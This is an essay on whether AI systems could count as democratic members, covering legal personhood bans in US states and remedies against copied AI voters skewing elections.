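Political theorists have examined what an AI would need to qualify as a member under the two main principles of membership, one of which includes everyone subjected to a decision and the other everyone affected by it. AI systems arguably stand in both relations already, since laws regulate them and political decisions affect what they can do. Their membership therefore depends on what kind of being can count as subjected or affected.

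The all-subjected principle could impose up to three conditions. The mildest is legal personality. Only something the law recognises as a person can have legal duties. New Zealand has recognised a river as a legal person, so a legislature could do the same for an AI. But this makes the condition circular as a test of who should vote, because a legislature elected by existing voters would decide who else was subject to its laws.

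A stricter condition is being able to comply with the law, which a river cannot do. In 2017 Henry Prakken found that even Dutch traffic law was hard for self-driving cars to follow, because its rules conflict and use vague terms. Today's language models are much better at interpreting vague rules, so this condition excludes fewer AI systems than it once did.

The strictest condition is the ability to recognise the law as legitimate. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that every legal system claims legitimate authority over its subjects. People who accept that claim obey the law because it is the law, whereas they avoid jumping off tall buildings only because they would get hurt. It is hard to tell from someone's behaviour which kind of motive they have. It may also be indeterminate whether an AI has moral beliefs, in which case it would be a borderline subject even if it obeyed every law.

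Applying the all-affected interests principle requires deciding which interests count. If being organised around a goal is enough, current AI systems qualify, but so do viruses. If a being must be able to form and pursue its own plan of life, a future AI could qualify without feeling anything, but young children would not qualify. If a being must be conscious, children and many animals qualify, and AI systems are borderline if there is no fact about whether they are conscious.

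The theorists conclude that a plausible account of democratic membership must require members to be capable of both having interests that matter and acting politically. On that account, a machine that could suffer but couldn't make political judgements would have no vote, although its interests would still deserve consideration, as an infant's do. A machine that could clearly make such judgements but whose consciousness was indeterminate would be a borderline member.

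### Laws that exclude AI

Some American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI, bodies of water, weather, plants or nonhuman animals, among other things. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, software and machines from the legal meaning of "person", after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 (according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In September a Kentucky Democrat announced another (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

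Supporters mainly want to keep humans accountable. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill argues that it would keep rights with people and prevent anyone from using AI to avoid accountability (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House Republicans, 2026) cites companies that appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives and a Wyoming candidate who tried to run an AI system for office. Pope Leo XIV told scientists in October 2026 that giving AI rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

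This worry is reasonable, because companies are legal persons and their owners often escape liability for the companies' debts. But a legislature could make developers liable for what their systems do without deciding whether those systems have interests. For voting, the stronger argument for a ban is that it removes any reason to manufacture voters, since a million copies without a vote have no more electoral influence than one.

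The main argument against these laws is that they have no procedure for correcting mistakes. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But he points out that none of the laws expires, requires a scientific review or distinguishes today's AI from later systems. In a survey he cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He recommends that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review. Rost overstates when he writes that the laws close the question permanently, since any later legislature could repeal them. A fixed review date would still help, because beings without votes can't press for repeal.

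The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. Critics writing for News From The States object that this rules on a metaphysical question. Tennessee's definition of "person" can work like a voting age, as a legal line that implies nothing about what AI systems are like. The Ohio bill's claim that no AI system is sentient would be unjustified if it were indeterminate whether some are.

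*Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that some of the states that enacted the bans have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. If an embryo counts because it could become a person, perhaps an AI that could become one should count too. A legislator could reply that an embryo develops into the later person, whereas a company usually replaces an old model with a new one. Legislators could also make human descent the criterion, but then they would have to give up the argument from potential.

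### Voters made to order

If a law gave AI systems a small vote, making enough copies of one could reverse the result. If A leads B by 52 votes to 48, and each AI prefers B and has a weight of 0.01, then n AIs add 0.01n votes to B's total. B wins when 0.01n is greater than 4, so 400 copies produce a tie and 401 reverse the result. In general, if A leads by L votes and each copy has weight w, B needs more than L/w copies to win.

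Lowering the weight of each copy makes reversing the result more expensive but doesn't prevent it. If running a copy for long enough to vote cost $1, B's supporters could reverse the result for $401. At a weight of 0.0001, they would need 40,001 copies, which would cost $40,001, or about $400 if the cost of a copy fell to one cent. Without a limit on copying, A's victory can't be robust, because B's supporters could add enough votes to overcome any lead. The result could also be reversed unintentionally, for example if a company ran 401 copies to answer customers' emails and they all preferred B.

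The forum post *Ideas wanted* asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if computers could run human minds and copy them repeatedly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds more generally. They point out that software can reproduce as fast as people can build hardware for it, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Democratic principles would then entitle an enormous digital majority to political control, including control over property rights and welfare payments. A basic income shared equally with these minds could fall below what a human needs to survive.

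Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any restriction on digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit reproduction. If people could duplicate themselves, societies would probably change their constitutions to stop the richest candidate from winning with "voting-clones". Shulman and Bostrom don't conclude, however, that humans should refuse to share power.

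They combine this test with two principles of non-discrimination. If two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, what they are made of and how they came into existence should not affect their moral status. These principles rule out ignoring a digital mind just because it runs on silicon. The principles leave more room for unequal votes, since two beings can have equal moral status without having equal political power.

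One reply, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. A single mind might gain far more from a resource than any human could, or many ordinary minds might outweigh humans collectively. The difference matters for voting because limits on copying address only the second possibility. If votes were proportional to stakes, a single digital mind with an enormous stake could still outvote everyone else.

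### Four remedies

Suppose B's supporters make 1,000 copies of one AI after the organisers announce the vote. At a weight of 0.01 each, the copies add ten votes to B's total, and B wins by 58 to 52. The table shows how four remedies would change that total and what kind of equality, besides equal weight, each would sacrifice.

| Remedy | B's total | Equality given up |
|---|---|---|
| One vote of 0.01 for each lineage | 48.01 | Equal votes for equally capable individuals |
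| A cap of 3 votes for all AI systems together | 51 | Equal treatment whatever a being is made of |
| Votes only for beings that existed before the announcement | 48 | Equal treatment of older and newer beings |
| Permits for no more than 300 copies | 51 | Equal freedom to reproduce |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicated themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. If someone made 400 copies, each of the 401 people would have 1/401 of a vote, so copying wouldn't increase their total voting power. This is fair to other voters, but it becomes less fair to the copies as they diverge. Identical twins each get a full vote, even though they began as one embryo.

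The lineage rule is also vague about where a lineage ends. B's supporters could retrain each copy slightly and call the results 1,000 new systems. Retraining can change a system hardly at all or a great deal, and there is no exact point at which a new lineage begins. If any way of founding a lineage were much easier than raising a child, people could use it to manufacture voters again.

A cap like the one considered for the fish needs no theory of copying, but again it protects A only when A's lead is larger than the cap. It also lets copies dilute the votes of other AI systems. If 100 independent systems prefer A, they would have one vote between them without the copies. Sharing the cap of three votes with the 1,000 copies would reduce that to 0.27. Dividing the cap by lineage would reduce this problem, as long as the organisers could tell lineages apart.

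The cutoff date resembles a registration deadline, which most people accept. A human who misses one vote can vote in the next one. But Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace digital minds frequently, and an AI that existed for only a week might miss every vote. B's supporters could also make their copies before the announcement. If they saved 1,000 copies to disk without running them, it might be indeterminate whether those copies already existed as voters.

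Controlling the creation of new beings leaves existing beings' votes unchanged. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits, and bonds that creators would post to cover their offspring's needs. But whoever distributes the permits can influence later elections, and bonds favour the rich. Enforcement is difficult when anyone can download a model and run it privately. If officials find illegal copies, deleting them or denying them votes penalises beings that did nothing wrong.

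Creators may also choose what their creations want. Shulman and Bostrom think it might be permissible to design digital minds that support certain human rights and privileges, partly because programmers have to give a new mind some preferences. But the same technique would let B's supporters build minds that preferred B. These minds' votes would mostly repeat their makers' preferences, so permits should limit how many voters one person can design as well as how many exist in total.

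For elections, sharing a vote within a lineage is the most defensible response to exact copies, because people would probably accept it for themselves. This rule also needs controls on creation to deal with new designs, and a way for copies that have lived separate lives to gain their own votes.

These voting rules don't carry over to a welfare sum. If 1,000 copies are separate beings and all are in pain, giving the lineage a single share would ignore almost all the suffering. Limiting creation avoids this only if the limit is in place before anyone makes the copies.
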